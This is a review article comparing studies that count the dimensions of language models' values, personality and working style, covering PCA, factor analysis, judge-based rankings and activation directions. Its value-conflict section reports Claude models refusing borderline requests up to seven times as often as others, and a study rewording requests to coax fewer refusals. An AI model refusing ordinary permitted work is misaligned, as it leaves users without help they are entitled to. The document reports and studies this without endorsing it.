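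Kirgis ran PCA on the ratings and plotted the first two components. The first mainly reflects how severely a model rates disloyalty. The second separates models that are stricter about sanctity from those that are stricter about fairness and liberty.

Kirgis chose two dimensions to draw the plot and does not report how much variation they explain, so the plot doesn't show that two are enough. The paper lists 21 models, but its appendix describes a table of 16 rows and 100 questions. In random data of that shape, the first component would explain about 12% of the variation.

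Models from the same developer tended to be close together. OpenAI's models, apart from the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, were all to the left of everyone else's on the loyalty axis. This axis may therefore largely separate one developer from the rest, much as the first axis in Congress largely separates the two parties. Rerunning PCA without OpenAI's models would show whether the others still differ along it.

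Plisiecki and colleagues linked the large first component they found in psychological questionnaires to claims of inner experience and socially desirable answers. This component is harder to explain by developer, because models from one company can score far apart on it. Scores range from −10.3 to 8.1. GPT-5.4 scores 1.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro −10.3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro −7.5. The more capable model scores lower in both pairs, and a small model, Command R7B, has the highest score, so ability may explain part of this component.

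That component explains 47.1% of the variation, far more than all five of Contreras's factors together. One reason is that Plisiecki and colleagues first reduced each questionnaire to a single score based on its main factor. If the same answering habit affects every questionnaire, this step preserves the habit's effect and discards much of the other variation.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, scored 106 models on ten values from Schwartz's theory and compared them with about 95,000 people from an international survey, but did not try to count dimensions. The models clustered tightly at the edge of the human range. About 92% of the squared distance between models and national groups came from a difference in their averages.

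When all the rows are models, PCA first subtracts the models' average answers, so what they share adds no dimensions. In a table containing both people and models, the difference between the models' average and people's could become the largest dimension. The first axis would then mainly separate people from models, as it would separate two polarised parties.

### Comparing the counts

| Study | Rows | Items | How the researchers set the number | Result |
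|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sühr and colleagues | 100 personas per model | 60 personality questions | Human theory | Five human factors not recovered |
| Peereboom and colleagues | About 400 repeats per model | 60 personality questions | Component size | 5 or 7, mostly uninterpretable |
| Rozen and colleagues | 300 answers per model and prompt type | 19 values | Flat map | 2, by choice |
| Biedma and colleagues | 525 combinations of model and settings | 197 value words | Component size | 3 |
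| Ye and colleagues | 693 combinations of model and prompt | Values scored from free text | PCA | 5 |
| Contreras | 25 models | 240 statements, mostly on conduct | Comparison of 5 to 9 factors | 5 (parallel analysis: 19) |
| Kirgis | 16 or 21 models | Ratings of moral violations | Flat plot | 2, by choice |
| Plisiecki and colleagues | 50 models | 45 questionnaire scores | Variation explained | 1 dominant |
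| Zhang and colleagues | 106 models | Ten values, from 625 scenarios | Schwartz's theory | 10, by assumption |

The two sets of five factors in the table describe different kinds of variation. Ye and colleagues' factors describe how value scores change across both models and prompts, while Contreras's describe how 25 models rate statements about themselves. There is no reason to expect the two sets to match, and their factor names hardly overlap. Where the table lists two dimensions, researchers chose that number so they could plot the results. The figure of ten comes from a theory about people.

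Only Contreras, Kirgis, and Plisiecki and colleagues derive dimensions from tables whose rows differ mainly because the models differ. Even these three asked about different things and summarised the answers differently. For example, averaging many questions into one score removes noise but hides any dimension that exists only within a questionnaire.

A fair comparison would give the same models all three sets of items and use one rule to choose the number of dimensions. It would also show whether the studies found the same dimension under different names. For example, Contreras's Responsiveness and Plisiecki and colleagues' first component might both partly reflect how readily a model agrees with statements about itself. If so, models' scores on the two would be strongly correlated.

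## How many dimensions appear in models' judgements and actions?

A model's description of itself can be a poor predictor of its behaviour. In Contreras's study, the two were barely correlated. Researchers can instead derive dimensions from behaviour by recording how models work on tasks or judge particular cases.

### The working style of agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, for example by running commands and reading the results. In September 2026 Zhao and colleagues published A-B-D (Agent Behavioral-Data), a method for finding dimensions in records of agents' work. They applied it to a sample of 27,803 runs by 80 models across 12 kinds of task, including software engineering, customer dialogue and scientific research.

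Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled up to three behaviours in each of the 947,383 steps and sorted them into ten groups, such as planning, reasoning, executing and retrieving information. Counting these labels gave 211 features of the agents' actions, such as how often an agent plans and how likely it is to plan straight after evaluating something. A program that counts words in categories such as pronouns, politeness and certainty gave 107 more features, which describe the agents' language.

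After adjusting for the task and the surrounding software, they kept only features that passed three tests:

1. When they split a model's runs on one kind of task in half, the two halves had to agree, with a reliability of at least 0.7. Of the 318 features, 179 passed.
2. Models that scored high on one kind of task had to tend to score high on others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3. This left 118.
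3. At least 10% of a feature's remaining variation had to lie between models. This left 79 features, 31 for actions and 48 for language.

About a third of the features that passed the first test failed the second, which means that many stable differences between models appear only on some kinds of task. Dropping these features makes sense in a search for general traits, but it also removes any dimension that matters for only one kind of work, much as pooling votes across topics can hide a dimension that appears only in votes on farming.

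Zhao and colleagues then ran separate factor analyses on the actions and the language. Parallel analysis kept two factors for actions, which explain 78% of the variance, and four for language, which explain 71%. They also repeated the whole procedure with each kind of task left out in turn. The last column shows how closely each factor matched the original when they did this, measured by Tucker congruence.

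| Factor | What high-scoring models do | Variance explained | Lowest congruence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | State a plan at almost every step | 43% of actions | 0.97 |
| Deliberate | Analyse each result before acting | 35% of actions | 0.97 |
| Talkative | Write full sentences, not terse notes | 28% of language | 0.89 |
| Responsible | Write "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | 19% of language | 0.93 |
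| Energetic | Narrate their own checking, with positive interjections | 17% of language | 0.86 |
| Absolutist | Use words like "not", "never" and "always" | 7% of language | 0.61 |

The two action factors appeared in all twelve repetitions. The language features gave four factors in half of the repetitions and three, five or six in the rest. Absolutist is the least stable factor. Removing the software engineering tasks changed it a great deal, and removing the dialogue tasks left no factor that corresponded to it.

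### Six factors or fewer?

Six is the sum of two separate counts, so a dimension that affects both actions and language could be counted twice. In the scores that Zhao and colleagues list for 78 models, Deliberate and Talkative correlate at about 0.60. Without six older models, including GPT-4o and three versions of Llama, the correlation falls to about 0.29. An analysis of all 79 features together might still find fewer than six factors.

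The two action factors are also less equal than their 43% and 35% shares of the variance suggest. Zhao and colleagues rotated the factors to make them easier to interpret, which kept the total at 78% but redistributed it between them. Before rotation, the shares were about 70% and 8%, as calculated from the loadings. One dominant dimension therefore runs from agents that mostly execute commands to agents that write out plans and analysis as they go, and a much smaller one separates planning from analysis. The smaller one is probably real, because its 8% is well above the roughly 2.6% of the original variance that the largest component in random data of this size would explain after the dominant dimension is subtracted.

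Overlap between the features makes the dominant dimension look larger. Twenty of the 31 action features directly measure planning or reasoning. A model that plans at most steps usually also plans after evaluating, after reflecting and after deciding, so several features record the same habit. The language categories overlap too, since function words include pronouns and pronouns include "we" and "you".

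The labels also may not mean what they seem to. One person labelled 56 steps, and their agreement with GPT-OSS-120B was 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model found planning in 22 of these steps, and the person found it in 11. The features are stable enough that they must reflect some consistent difference between models, but that difference may not be exactly what a person would call planning.

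Leaving out tasks also can't show whether the factors depend on particular developers. On Planful, 15 of OpenAI's 18 models score below average, and the gap between OpenAI's models and all the others accounts for about a third of the variance. OpenAI doesn't reveal the full reasoning of its commercial models, so some of their plans may be missing from the records, but missing plans can't easily explain the low scores of its two open models, whose reasoning is readable.

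The factors also partly separate old models from new ones. Newer models tend to score higher on Planful (a correlation of 0.42 between score and release date) and lower on Energetic (−0.53) and Responsible (−0.68). Planful is the only factor on which higher-scoring models tend to succeed at more tasks (a correlation of 0.38).

These factors describe working style more than values. An agent that states a plan at every step isn't necessarily more honest or more concerned about harm, and even the label "Responsible" refers to a way of writing. The study is therefore better evidence that a few dimensions can summarise how agents work than that a few can summarise what they value.

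The factors are also nearly unrelated to the models' answers on a Big Five personality questionnaire. The average absolute correlation is 0.11, and no correlation is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Planful correlates at only 0.12 with conscientiousness, the trait that seems to match it. In people, self-reported traits typically correlate at about 0.30 with matching behaviour. But some of the factors only loosely match the traits they are paired with. Zhao and colleagues pair extraversion with Energetic, which depends on phrases like "let me check" that a sociable person need not use.

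### Models that judge one another

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, start from a stated value instead of looking for one in the data. They write a "constitution", a list of criteria for a value such as universal kindness. Two models reply to the same question, usually taken from Reddit, and a third judges which reply fits the constitution better or declares a tie. The models that reply don't see the constitution. Each judge sees the replies in both orders, and if its preference reverses when the order changes, the result counts as a tie.

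The statistical model gives each language model two lists of d numbers. Its disposition, v, describes its replies on d dimensions, and its lens, u, describes how much weight it gives each dimension when judging. Multiplying a judge's lens by a model's disposition, dimension by dimension, and adding the results gives u·v. When a judge compares models j and k, each verdict has a weight:

- j is better: exp(u·vⱼ)
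- k is better: exp(u·vₖ)
- tie: λ × exp((u·vⱼ + u·vₖ) / 2)

The probability of a verdict is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights, and a larger λ makes ties more likely. Suppose kindness has two dimensions, comfort and practical help. Model X has the disposition (1, 0) and model Y has (0, 1). A judge with the lens (1, 0) compares the models only on comfort. If λ is 1, the weights are 2.72 for X, 1 for Y and 1.65 for a tie, so the judge picks X 51% of the time and Y 19% of the time. For a judge with the lens (0, 1), these two percentages are swapped.

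If d is 1, all judges must rank the models in the same order or its exact reverse, and can otherwise differ only in how strongly they prefer one model to another. If d equals the number of models, N, every judge can have its own unrelated ranking, so using d dimensions to describe the judgements doesn't compress them.

Chang and colleagues hide some of the comparisons and choose the number of dimensions, d, that best predicts them. The best d is often N, though two dimensions predict almost as well for small groups of models. With 37 models, the predictions improved until d reached about 30, then levelled off. Even for a single value, kindness, using only a few dimensions loses some information about which models prefer which models' replies.

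The test used 140,000 comparisons, while a statistical model with 30 dimensions has only about 2,200 numbers in its lenses and dispositions. With so much data, even a small but consistent quirk of one judge can improve the predictions enough to justify another dimension, so the result doesn't mean that language models have 30 values. As with roll-call votes, the number of dimensions depends on how large an improvement the researcher requires.

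The number of dimensions also depends as much on the judges as on the models they judge. If all judges read the constitution the same way, one dimension would be enough, however many ways the replies differed. In one experiment, Chang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku play 20 historical figures and plotted the results in two dimensions. The judges' lenses lay along an axis from secular figures such as Richard Feynman to religious ones such as Pope Francis. That axis describes disagreement about what kindness means, so it need not match any difference in how kindly the figures behave.

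EigenBench ranks models by a single score each, an average of the judges' verdicts that gives more weight to higher-scoring judges. The ranking depends partly on the questions. Grok 4 ranked fourth of five models for kindness on the Reddit questions but a close second on requests that volunteers wrote for chatbots.

Instructions have a larger effect. Chang and colleagues gave five models five personas each, including a Taoist and a corporate one. Differences between the models' average scores accounted for 21% of the variance in kindness scores. They attribute the other 79% to the personas, but that share also includes differences in how the models respond to the same persona. A profile measured without a persona may therefore predict little about how kind a model will seem when given one.

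Asking the models to rate themselves gives different results again. Grok 4 rated itself 7 out of 7 on kindness, but its peers placed it sixth of eight. Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating and came third. Across the eight models, self-ratings and EigenBench scores correlate at about 0.39 for kindness, −0.35 for conservatism and 0.08 for concern for nature. Eight models are too few to measure any of these correlations precisely, but the results give no sign that self-ratings predict EigenBench scores well.

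### Who owns the grass rabbit?

Property disputes allow a direct comparison of the number of dimensions in people's and models' judgements. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns That?*, wrote 42 short scenarios with two to four claimants. In one, A gives B a bundle of wild grass, and B spends a long time weaving it into a rabbit. The respondents, 108 people in China and 24 models, divided 100 points between the claimants according to how strongly the rabbit belonged to each. Each model answered every scenario five times.

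In a scenario with two claimants, only one share can vary freely, because it determines the other. Across all 42 scenarios, 55 shares can vary freely. Xiao and colleagues ran separate PCAs for people and models, and found that explaining 80% of the variance took 18 components for people and 14 for models.

The models' judgements therefore vary along slightly fewer dimensions than people's by this measure, but the difference in how widely they vary is much larger. Along the 18 human components, the models' total variance is about a third of the human variance. A count of dimensions doesn't show how strongly a group disagrees, because its members can disagree mildly in many ways.

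Average answers don't affect the counts of 14 and 18 either, because PCA subtracts averages first. For example, neither count reflects that when the material changes from grass to gold, people give the maker 43 fewer points on average, while models give 21 fewer.

The figure of 14 also reflects some random variation, because each of a model's five answers is a separate row. Sets of answers from different models are about 1.8 times as far apart as repeated sets from the same model. Since variance grows with the square of distance, roughly 1/1.8², or 30%, of the variance in the models' table comes from differences among a model's repeated answers. Averaging each model's answers first would remove most of this variance and might lower the count.

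Explaining 80% of the variance here takes 14 components, whereas two factors explain 78% of the variance in agents' actions. The difference probably comes mainly from the data. Many of the action features overlap, and each model's scores are averages over about 350 runs. The ownership scenarios describe separate disputes, and each row is a single set of answers. If Xiao and colleagues had asked about the grass rabbit in ten slightly different ways, fewer components would have reached 80%.

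Xiao and colleagues did not test whether these judgements guide behaviour, such as whether an agent asks the right person before giving something away.

### When two values conflict

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test using Anthropic's list of 3,307 values. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, they drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had language models write requests in which the two conflict. In one, an internet company asks whether to charge poor rural areas less than rich cities, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. Claude Opus 4 argued for the lower prices, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profit.

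Twelve models from four developers answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a range of possible responses, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and the researchers used this range to score the models' responses on both values. They then selected 43,960 scenarios on which the models disagreed, with a standard deviation of at least 1.5 across the twelve scores for one of the values.

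Zhang and colleagues found that some of the differences between twelve models matched their developers and others didn't. Claude models emphasised ethical responsibility more than the others, and OpenAI's models tended to favour efficiency. Emphasis on business effectiveness or social equity varied from model to model without a clear pattern by developer. A single axis that separates developers would therefore miss some of the variation. The study did not count dimensions, and a comparison of twelve models can reveal at most eleven.

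The way the researchers selected the scenarios can affect the results of PCA on these data. If eleven models give the same score and one differs, the standard deviation reaches 1.5 only when the eleven are at one end of the scale and the other model is at the opposite end. The selection therefore favours scenarios that split the models into groups, and PCA may understate the size of a dimension on which only one model stands out.

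Refusals could also create a dimension of their own, because one refusal can lower the scores for two values at once. In one scenario, a user who claimed to be helping the police asked how investigators recover deleted files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused and scored 2 for "legal justice" and 0 for "experience sharing". Zhang and colleagues report that Claude models refused up to seven times as often as others. They also caution that the values come from Claude's conversations and that Claude models did most of the scoring.

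### Do a model's values predict its behaviour elsewhere?

Tim, a researcher writing on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, used these scenarios to rank the values of each model. The analysis treats every scenario as a contest, which the value with the higher score wins. Each value gets a strength, θ, and apart from a correction for requests worded to favour one side,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(θ_B − θ_A))

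GPT-4.1-mini, for example, has a strength of 1.71 for "dramatic craft" and −0.02 for "narrative restraint", so dramatic craft should win about 85% of their contests. For Grok 4, the two strengths differ by 7.10, so dramatic craft is almost certain to win.

Tim fitted the rankings to 90% of the scenarios and predicted the winners in the rest, repeating this with 50 random splits. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok 4, compared with 50% for guessing, so a ranking summarizes some models well and others poorly. Either the less predictable models have values that depend more on context, or the estimated strengths of their values are too noisy, since each of the 3,302 values appears in only about 27 scenarios on average.

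A single ranking shared by all the models would be a more demanding baseline. Tim doesn't report this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 88.1% depends on Grok 4's own profile. The problem is smaller than it would be with ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues chose scenarios on which models disagree.

Tim then tested the rankings in longer conversations, using an automated tool called Petri to have an AI auditor talk with four models and to rate how strongly each model expressed the two values in a pair. Within each model, the value with the higher θ was rated higher more often than chance would predict. The rankings also predicted which of two models would favour a value more strongly, but only for some pairs of models. The test covered only 20 pairs of values, which Claude Opus 4.5 selected from those with large predicted differences, and the four models' rankings had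 already predicted hidden scenarios well. Results for typical values and models would probably be weaker.

The rankings did not help to predict refusals. Tim rewrote borderline requests to include values that a model ranks highly, expecting it to refuse less often, but the overall refusal rate didn't fall. Tim suggests that training may have given models something like firm rules that override their other values. The test may also have been too weak. Grok 4 ranks academic excellence highly, so one request for reasons why women are terrible drivers mentioned that the user had just taken a calculus exam, which gave the model little reason to comply.

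The successful predictions do not show that a compressed profile works, because Tim's rankings use a separate number for each of 3,302 values. EigenBench compares different degrees of compression, but only on further verdicts from the same judges about the same models. In the A-B-D study, a few factors summarise behaviour across many kinds of task, but Zhao and colleagues had already removed the features that didn't carry over from one kind to another.

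A profile also predicts averages much better than single actions. For the median action feature in the A-B-D study, differences between models account for 16% of the variation. A model's true average on that feature therefore correlates at √0.16, or 0.4, with its behaviour in one run, but at about 0.92 with its average over 30 runs. Such a profile could help a developer compare two models over thousands of tasks much more than it would help a user predict an agent's next action.

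A researcher could use the value-conflict data to test directly whether a few dimensions can summarise the twelve models' scores. They could reduce the scores to one, two or more dimensions, use those to predict each model's scores on scenarios left out of the analysis, and check whether the predictions are more accurate than the average score of the other models. To test whether the dimensions also predict behaviour in a new setting, they could keep the dimensions fixed and repeat the comparison on agents' actions in tasks where the same values conflict.

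## How many dimensions appear within one model, across conversations and roles?

A model's average profile doesn't show how much its values change from one conversation to the next. The largest study of these changes, Anthropic's July 2026 project, compressed Claude's values into four axes. Other researchers have asked one model to answer in the roles of many different people, or have looked for values in the numbers inside the network.

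### The source of the 3,307 values

The list of values comes from *Values in the Wild* by Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025). They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's reply depended more on interpretation than on facts. They defined a value as any normative consideration that guides how a model chooses a response. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and named the values in it. For example, if a user complained that a job didn't match their role and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

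Each conversation had four value labels on average. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of conversations and professionalism in 22.9%, but three-quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04%, or about 120 conversations. Two unrelated values that rare would be expected to occur together in an average of 0.05 conversations out of 308,210. Correlations between such values are almost impossible to measure, so researchers have to merge values before looking for dimensions.

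Huang and colleagues also sorted the values by meaning into five broad groups: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. These groups are clusters, so they don't conflict with Anthropic's later count of four axes.

Many of the values Claude expresses depend on the subject. It tends to express "healthy boundaries" when giving relationship advice, and it often expresses authenticity when the user values it. Researchers who ignored this could mistake differences between users for differences in how Claude responds.

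### Four axes from 309,815 conversations

For the 2026 study, Anthropic sampled about 5,000 conversations on subjective tasks for each combination of three models and 20 languages. Claude marked each of the 339 merged values as present or absent, and the researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

A common way to control for topic is to subtract each topic's average. Suppose Claude encourages the user in 40% of conversations about creative writing and 10% of those about contracts. An encouraging reply then counts as 0.6 above expectation in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Without this correction, the largest axis might only separate emotional subjects from technical ones. But the correction also removes some real information about Claude's values, such as whether Claude is always warmer about grief than about tax.

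The researchers then looked for values that tended to appear together, and found these four axes:

| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | Accommodation, adaptability | Responsible guidance, harm reduction |
| Warmth–rigour | Positive framing, encouragement | Accuracy, transparency |
| Depth–brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance |
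| Candour–execution | Intellectual honesty, humility | Results orientation, optimisation |

The two ends of an axis are not always opposites. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a news article about the study, more deference tended to come with less caution, and more warmth with less rigour. But depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candour and execution.

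This matters because a position on an axis is roughly the amount of one end minus the amount of the other. A conversation that expresses three candour values and three execution values therefore gets about the same position as one that expresses none of either. When the two ends don't trade off, two separate scores would describe a conversation better because they preserve this difference.

### What 15% means

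The four axes capture 15% of the variation. According to The Decoder, this is a share of what remained after the controls. If the controls removed 30% of the original variation, for example, the axes would capture 15% of the remaining 70%, or about 10% of the original.

Four axes that explain about 15% of the variance are too few to describe individual conversations well. If all the values count equally, predictions based on a conversation's positions on the four axes would typically correlate with the actual labels at about √0.15, or 0.39. The predictions would be better for the few values that dominate each axis and worse for most others. On each axis, roughly 250 to 280 of the 339 values contribute less than average.

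Still, 15% is more than ten times what four axes would capture in a table of random data the same size. The figure may also understate how closely the values are related, because yes-or-no labels weaken correlations.

Labelling values as either present or absent can weaken the correlations between them, especially when the values are rare. Suppose each value has an underlying strength in every conversation, and the labelling model marks it as present when that strength passes a threshold. Suppose also that the strengths follow bell curves and every pair correlates at 0.5, so that one dimension explains about half of the variation in strength. If each value passes the threshold in half of the conversations, the labels correlate at 0.33. If each passes it in only 5%, the labels correlate at about 0.20, and the same dimension explains about 20% of the variation in the labels.

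Labelling errors further weaken the correlations between values. Suppose the labelling model misses a fifth of the cases where a value is present and wrongly marks it as present in 2% of the others. If its errors on different values are unrelated, the correlations fall by nearly half. The dimension that explained half of the underlying variation then explains only about 10% of the variation in the labels.

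But labeling errors can also make an axis look larger. The Decoder reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, assigned the labels. If it tended to mark "encouragement" whenever it marked "warmth" because the words have similar meanings, the axis would partly reflect how Sonnet uses words. Using a different model to label each value would reduce this problem, since the models' errors would be less likely to coincide.

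The 15% figure therefore can't show how much structure the four axes miss. Labelling the same replies twice would help show how much of the remaining 85% is noise. If only 30% of the variation in the labels were repeatable, the four axes could account for up to half of that repeatable variation.

### Differences between the three models

The table gives Anthropic's average position for each model, in standard deviations from the overall mean. Positive numbers mean deference rather than caution, brevity rather than depth, and warmth rather than rigour.

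| Model | Deference or caution | Brevity or depth | Warmth or rigour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Opus 4.6 | +0.09 | +0.08 | −0.10 |
| Opus 4.7 | −0.24 | −0.23 | −0.07 |

The last figure is a calculation rather than a published result. The sample contains the same number of conversations with each model, so the three averages on each axis should add up to about zero. On the fourth axis, Opus 4.7 leans towards candour and Opus 4.6 towards execution.

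Each average covers about 100,000 conversations, so these differences are far too large to be sampling error, but they are small compared with the differences between individual conversations. The largest gap, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on deference and caution, is 0.38 standard deviations. If positions follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical.

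Differences between the three models explain only about 3% of the variation along this axis. The share was 16% for the median action feature in Zhao and colleagues' study of agents, but they compared many more models and excluded features on which models differed little.

Three models can differ along at most two dimensions. The first two columns of the table are almost identical, so the deference–caution and depth–brevity axes give nearly the same information about how these models differ. A single dimension accounts for about 86% of the models' differences across the three columns.

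The match may occur because the two axes share some of their most important values. Accommodation and respect for preferences are prominent at both the deference and brevity ends, so training that made a model more accommodating would move it along both axes. With only three models, the match could also be a coincidence.

Anthropic is somewhat reassured that the profiles fit people's impressions of the models. Sonnet 4.6 has a reputation for warmth, and users have commented that Opus 4.7 hedges its answers more than other models. The Decoder objects that the results largely match Anthropic's own descriptions of its models, so the agreement isn't an independent check. The agreement also tests only the content of the axes, not their number, since people could recognise Sonnet as warm whether there were two axes or twenty.

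### Differences between languages

Claude's values also vary with the language of the conversation. Claude expresses the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it more often uses humour and affirms the user's ideas. It expresses the most rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenges assumptions and asks for evidence. It is most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English, and it leans towards candour in Dutch and execution in Indonesian.

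Languages differ most on warmth–rigour and candour–execution, and least on deference–caution and depth–brevity. The models differ most on deference–caution and depth–brevity, where the largest gaps between them are 0.38 and 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 on warmth–rigour. Keeping only those two axes would therefore discard the ones that best separate languages.

Some of the differences between languages might come from the labels. A model trained mostly on English text could label a polite formula that is routine in Hindi as unusually warm. The Decoder reports that Anthropic tested for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but could not rule out all bias.

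Users may also write in a different tone in each language, even when their requests match on everything the study controlled for. A friendlier message might get a warmer reply in any language. Comparing Claude's replies to translations of the same messages would test more directly whether language itself affects them.

### One model answering as many people

The four axes describe ordinary conversations, in which few users tell Claude to answer as someone else. Asking a model to play different people can produce larger differences, and Schwartz's theory of human values predicts their pattern.

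Schwartz's original theory arranges ten values in a circle. Self-direction and stimulation, which concern independence and novelty, are opposite security, conformity and tradition. Power and achievement, which concern status and success, are opposite benevolence, which concerns the welfare of friends and family, and universalism, which concerns the welfare of everyone else. Hedonism, the pursuit of pleasure, lies between stimulation and achievement. A later version divides some of these values to make 19, for example by treating the protection of nature as a separate value within universalism.

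Rozen and colleagues, who used the 19-value version, measured how closely each model reproduced this circle with each type of prompt. They compared the model's two-dimensional map of the values with one based on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The table gives the range of results across six models, each at two levels of randomness. A result of zero would be a perfect match.

| Instruction | Distance from the human map |
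|---|---|
| Answer the questionnaire, with no persona | 0.42–0.92 |
| Answer as someone with a given age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Answer as someone with a given name | 0.12–0.71 |
| Answer as a character the model has invented | 0.22–0.58 |
| Answer as someone who holds a given value | 0.10–0.23 |

Naming a value gave the closest match overall, but Gemma 2 9B scored 0.12 with people's names alone, almost as good as its best result with values.

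Rozen and colleagues also examined why naming a value worked. The named value scored highest, its neighbours on the circle scored slightly lower, and scores kept falling towards the opposite side. In every model except Gemma 2 9B, the average scores followed a cosine-like curve around the circle.

A table that follows this wave exactly has two dimensions. Let A be the angle of the named value on the circle and V the angle of the value being scored. The score is

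average + b × cos(V − A) = average + b × cos V × cos A + b × sin V × sin A

where b is the height of the wave. This has the same form as the rule for the toy models, which added loading × position to an average, but with two such terms. The persona's two positions are cos A and sin A, and the loadings are b × cos V and b × sin V. Personas spread evenly around the circle would give two equally large dimensions.

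Two dimensions are therefore more than a convenient way to plot the results, although averaging over all the personas may hide smaller dimensions that appear in only some of them. The number still depends on which personas are used. If the researchers had used only two opposite values, such as self-direction and conformity, the wave would have produced one dimension. Describing Lu and colleagues' 275 characters took up to 19 components, although these described activity inside the network rather than answers.

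The choice of questionnaire also limits which dimensions can appear. Huang and colleagues found that practical and epistemic values, such as thoroughness and analytical rigour, made up more than half of the values Claude expressed. Few of the human value frameworks they examined include values of this kind. A questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory would be poorly suited to detecting an axis from depth to brevity, even if that were the largest difference between a model's conversations.

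### Value directions inside the network

Researchers can also look for values in a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The activations at one layer specify a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the activations change in a consistent way whenever a value is present, that change is a direction in this space.

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) found directions for Schwartz's ten values. They had models answer 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, both without instructions and with an instruction to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer expressed the value. Each direction was the average activation for answers that expressed the value minus the average for answers that didn't.

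Adding a value's direction to a model's activations made the model express that value more strongly. The relationships between the ten directions also reproduced the correlations that Schwartz's theory predicts.

For each value, the direction from answers with an instruction only partly overlapped with the direction from answers without one. The part found only with an instruction made models more obedient in general, even in translation tasks. Persona studies may therefore partly measure how strongly a model follows instructions. A more obedient model might have a larger b in the wave formula, which would not show which values it favours without a persona.

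Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied how models represent the same six moral foundations that Kirgis used. For each foundation, a simple classifier learned to distinguish moral sentences from similar neutral ones using a network's activations. Each classifier gives one direction. The main tests used two small models trained to predict text but not to act as assistants.

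The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The average cosine between the six moral directions was about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The models therefore represent the six foundations separately, but the directions share a component, perhaps one that marks a sentence as being about morality. Reblitz-Richardson notes that this component could also reflect the emotional tone of the sentences.

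Reblitz-Richardson also used PCA to count the dimensions that the six directions span and found five, the most possible after subtracting their average. This is weak evidence that the foundations are distinct, because subtracting the average removes what the directions share. Even if every pair of directions had a cosine of 0.9, and so pointed almost the same way, what remained after the subtraction would be spread equally over five dimensions. The average cosine of 0.26 between the directions is better evidence that the foundations are distinct.

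Even that figure may be too low. Each classifier learned 2,049 numbers from only 64 sentences, so the estimated directions are noisy, and unrelated errors in them look like real differences. If each estimated direction had a cosine of 0.8 with its true direction, and the errors were unrelated, a true overlap of 0.41 would appear as 0.26.

### Why internal directions don't settle the question

Neither study can show how many dimensions a model's behaviour has. A direction is how a network represents a value, but the number of dimensions in a value profile depends on how much the model's use of each value varies and which values vary together. Suppose a network represents warmth and encouragement in directions at right angles, but every conversation that activates one activates the other equally. A researcher who labelled the replies would find one dimension, although the network uses two directions.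 Two overlapping directions could also produce two behavioural dimensions if the network amplified the small difference between them.

The geometry also doesn't show which values a model prefers. Two models could represent loyalty and fairness in the same way, yet one might usually favour loyalty and the other fairness. This is especially clear for classifiers that only detect moral content in sentences, since a model can recognise an act as disloyal without giving loyalty any weight in its own advice.

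Reblitz-Richardson trained classifiers on dilemmas involving two moral foundations, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. The direction for each dilemma overlapped more with the directions for its own two foundations than with those for a mismatched pair. But most of it lay outside the plane formed by its own two foundations. The directions for care and authority are therefore not enough to reconstruct how a model represents a conflict between them, or to predict which side it will take.

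Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by changing a model's activations and then labelling the values in its replies. If pushing the model towards warmth made its answers to the same requests less rigorous, the trade-off on Anthropic's second axis would come at least partly from the network. If rigour stayed the same, the axis might depend more on what people ask for.

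## Does naming axes and clusters afterwards bring the researcher's bias back in?

A program that searches Claude's conversations for axes returns a list of numbers for each axis, one per value. Researchers then look at which values have the largest numbers and choose a name that seems to cover them, such as "warmth" or "rigour". This name is a post hoc label, because researchers choose it after seeing what the axis or cluster contains.

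Supporters of this "bottom-up" approach consider it a strength that the names come last. Zhao and colleagues point out that earlier studies of models chose their traits in advance or started from human trait words, while their own study computed six factors from agents' behaviour and only then named them. This keeps some expectations out, but researchers still make several other choices before they name anything.

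### Choices that come before the name

1. Researchers write or select the items. Contreras's questionnaire barely mentions loyalty, so loyalty could not become one of its dimensions.
2. They merge values that seem to mean the same thing.
3. They choose how many axes to keep, often preferring a number that gives readable results.
4. They rotate the axes.
5. They name them.

Merging items can create or remove an axis. Suppose a list contains honesty, truthfulness, frankness and sincerity, and each pair correlates at 0.5. Kept separate, the four form a component that explains as much variance as 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 items. The component disappears if the researcher merges them into one item.

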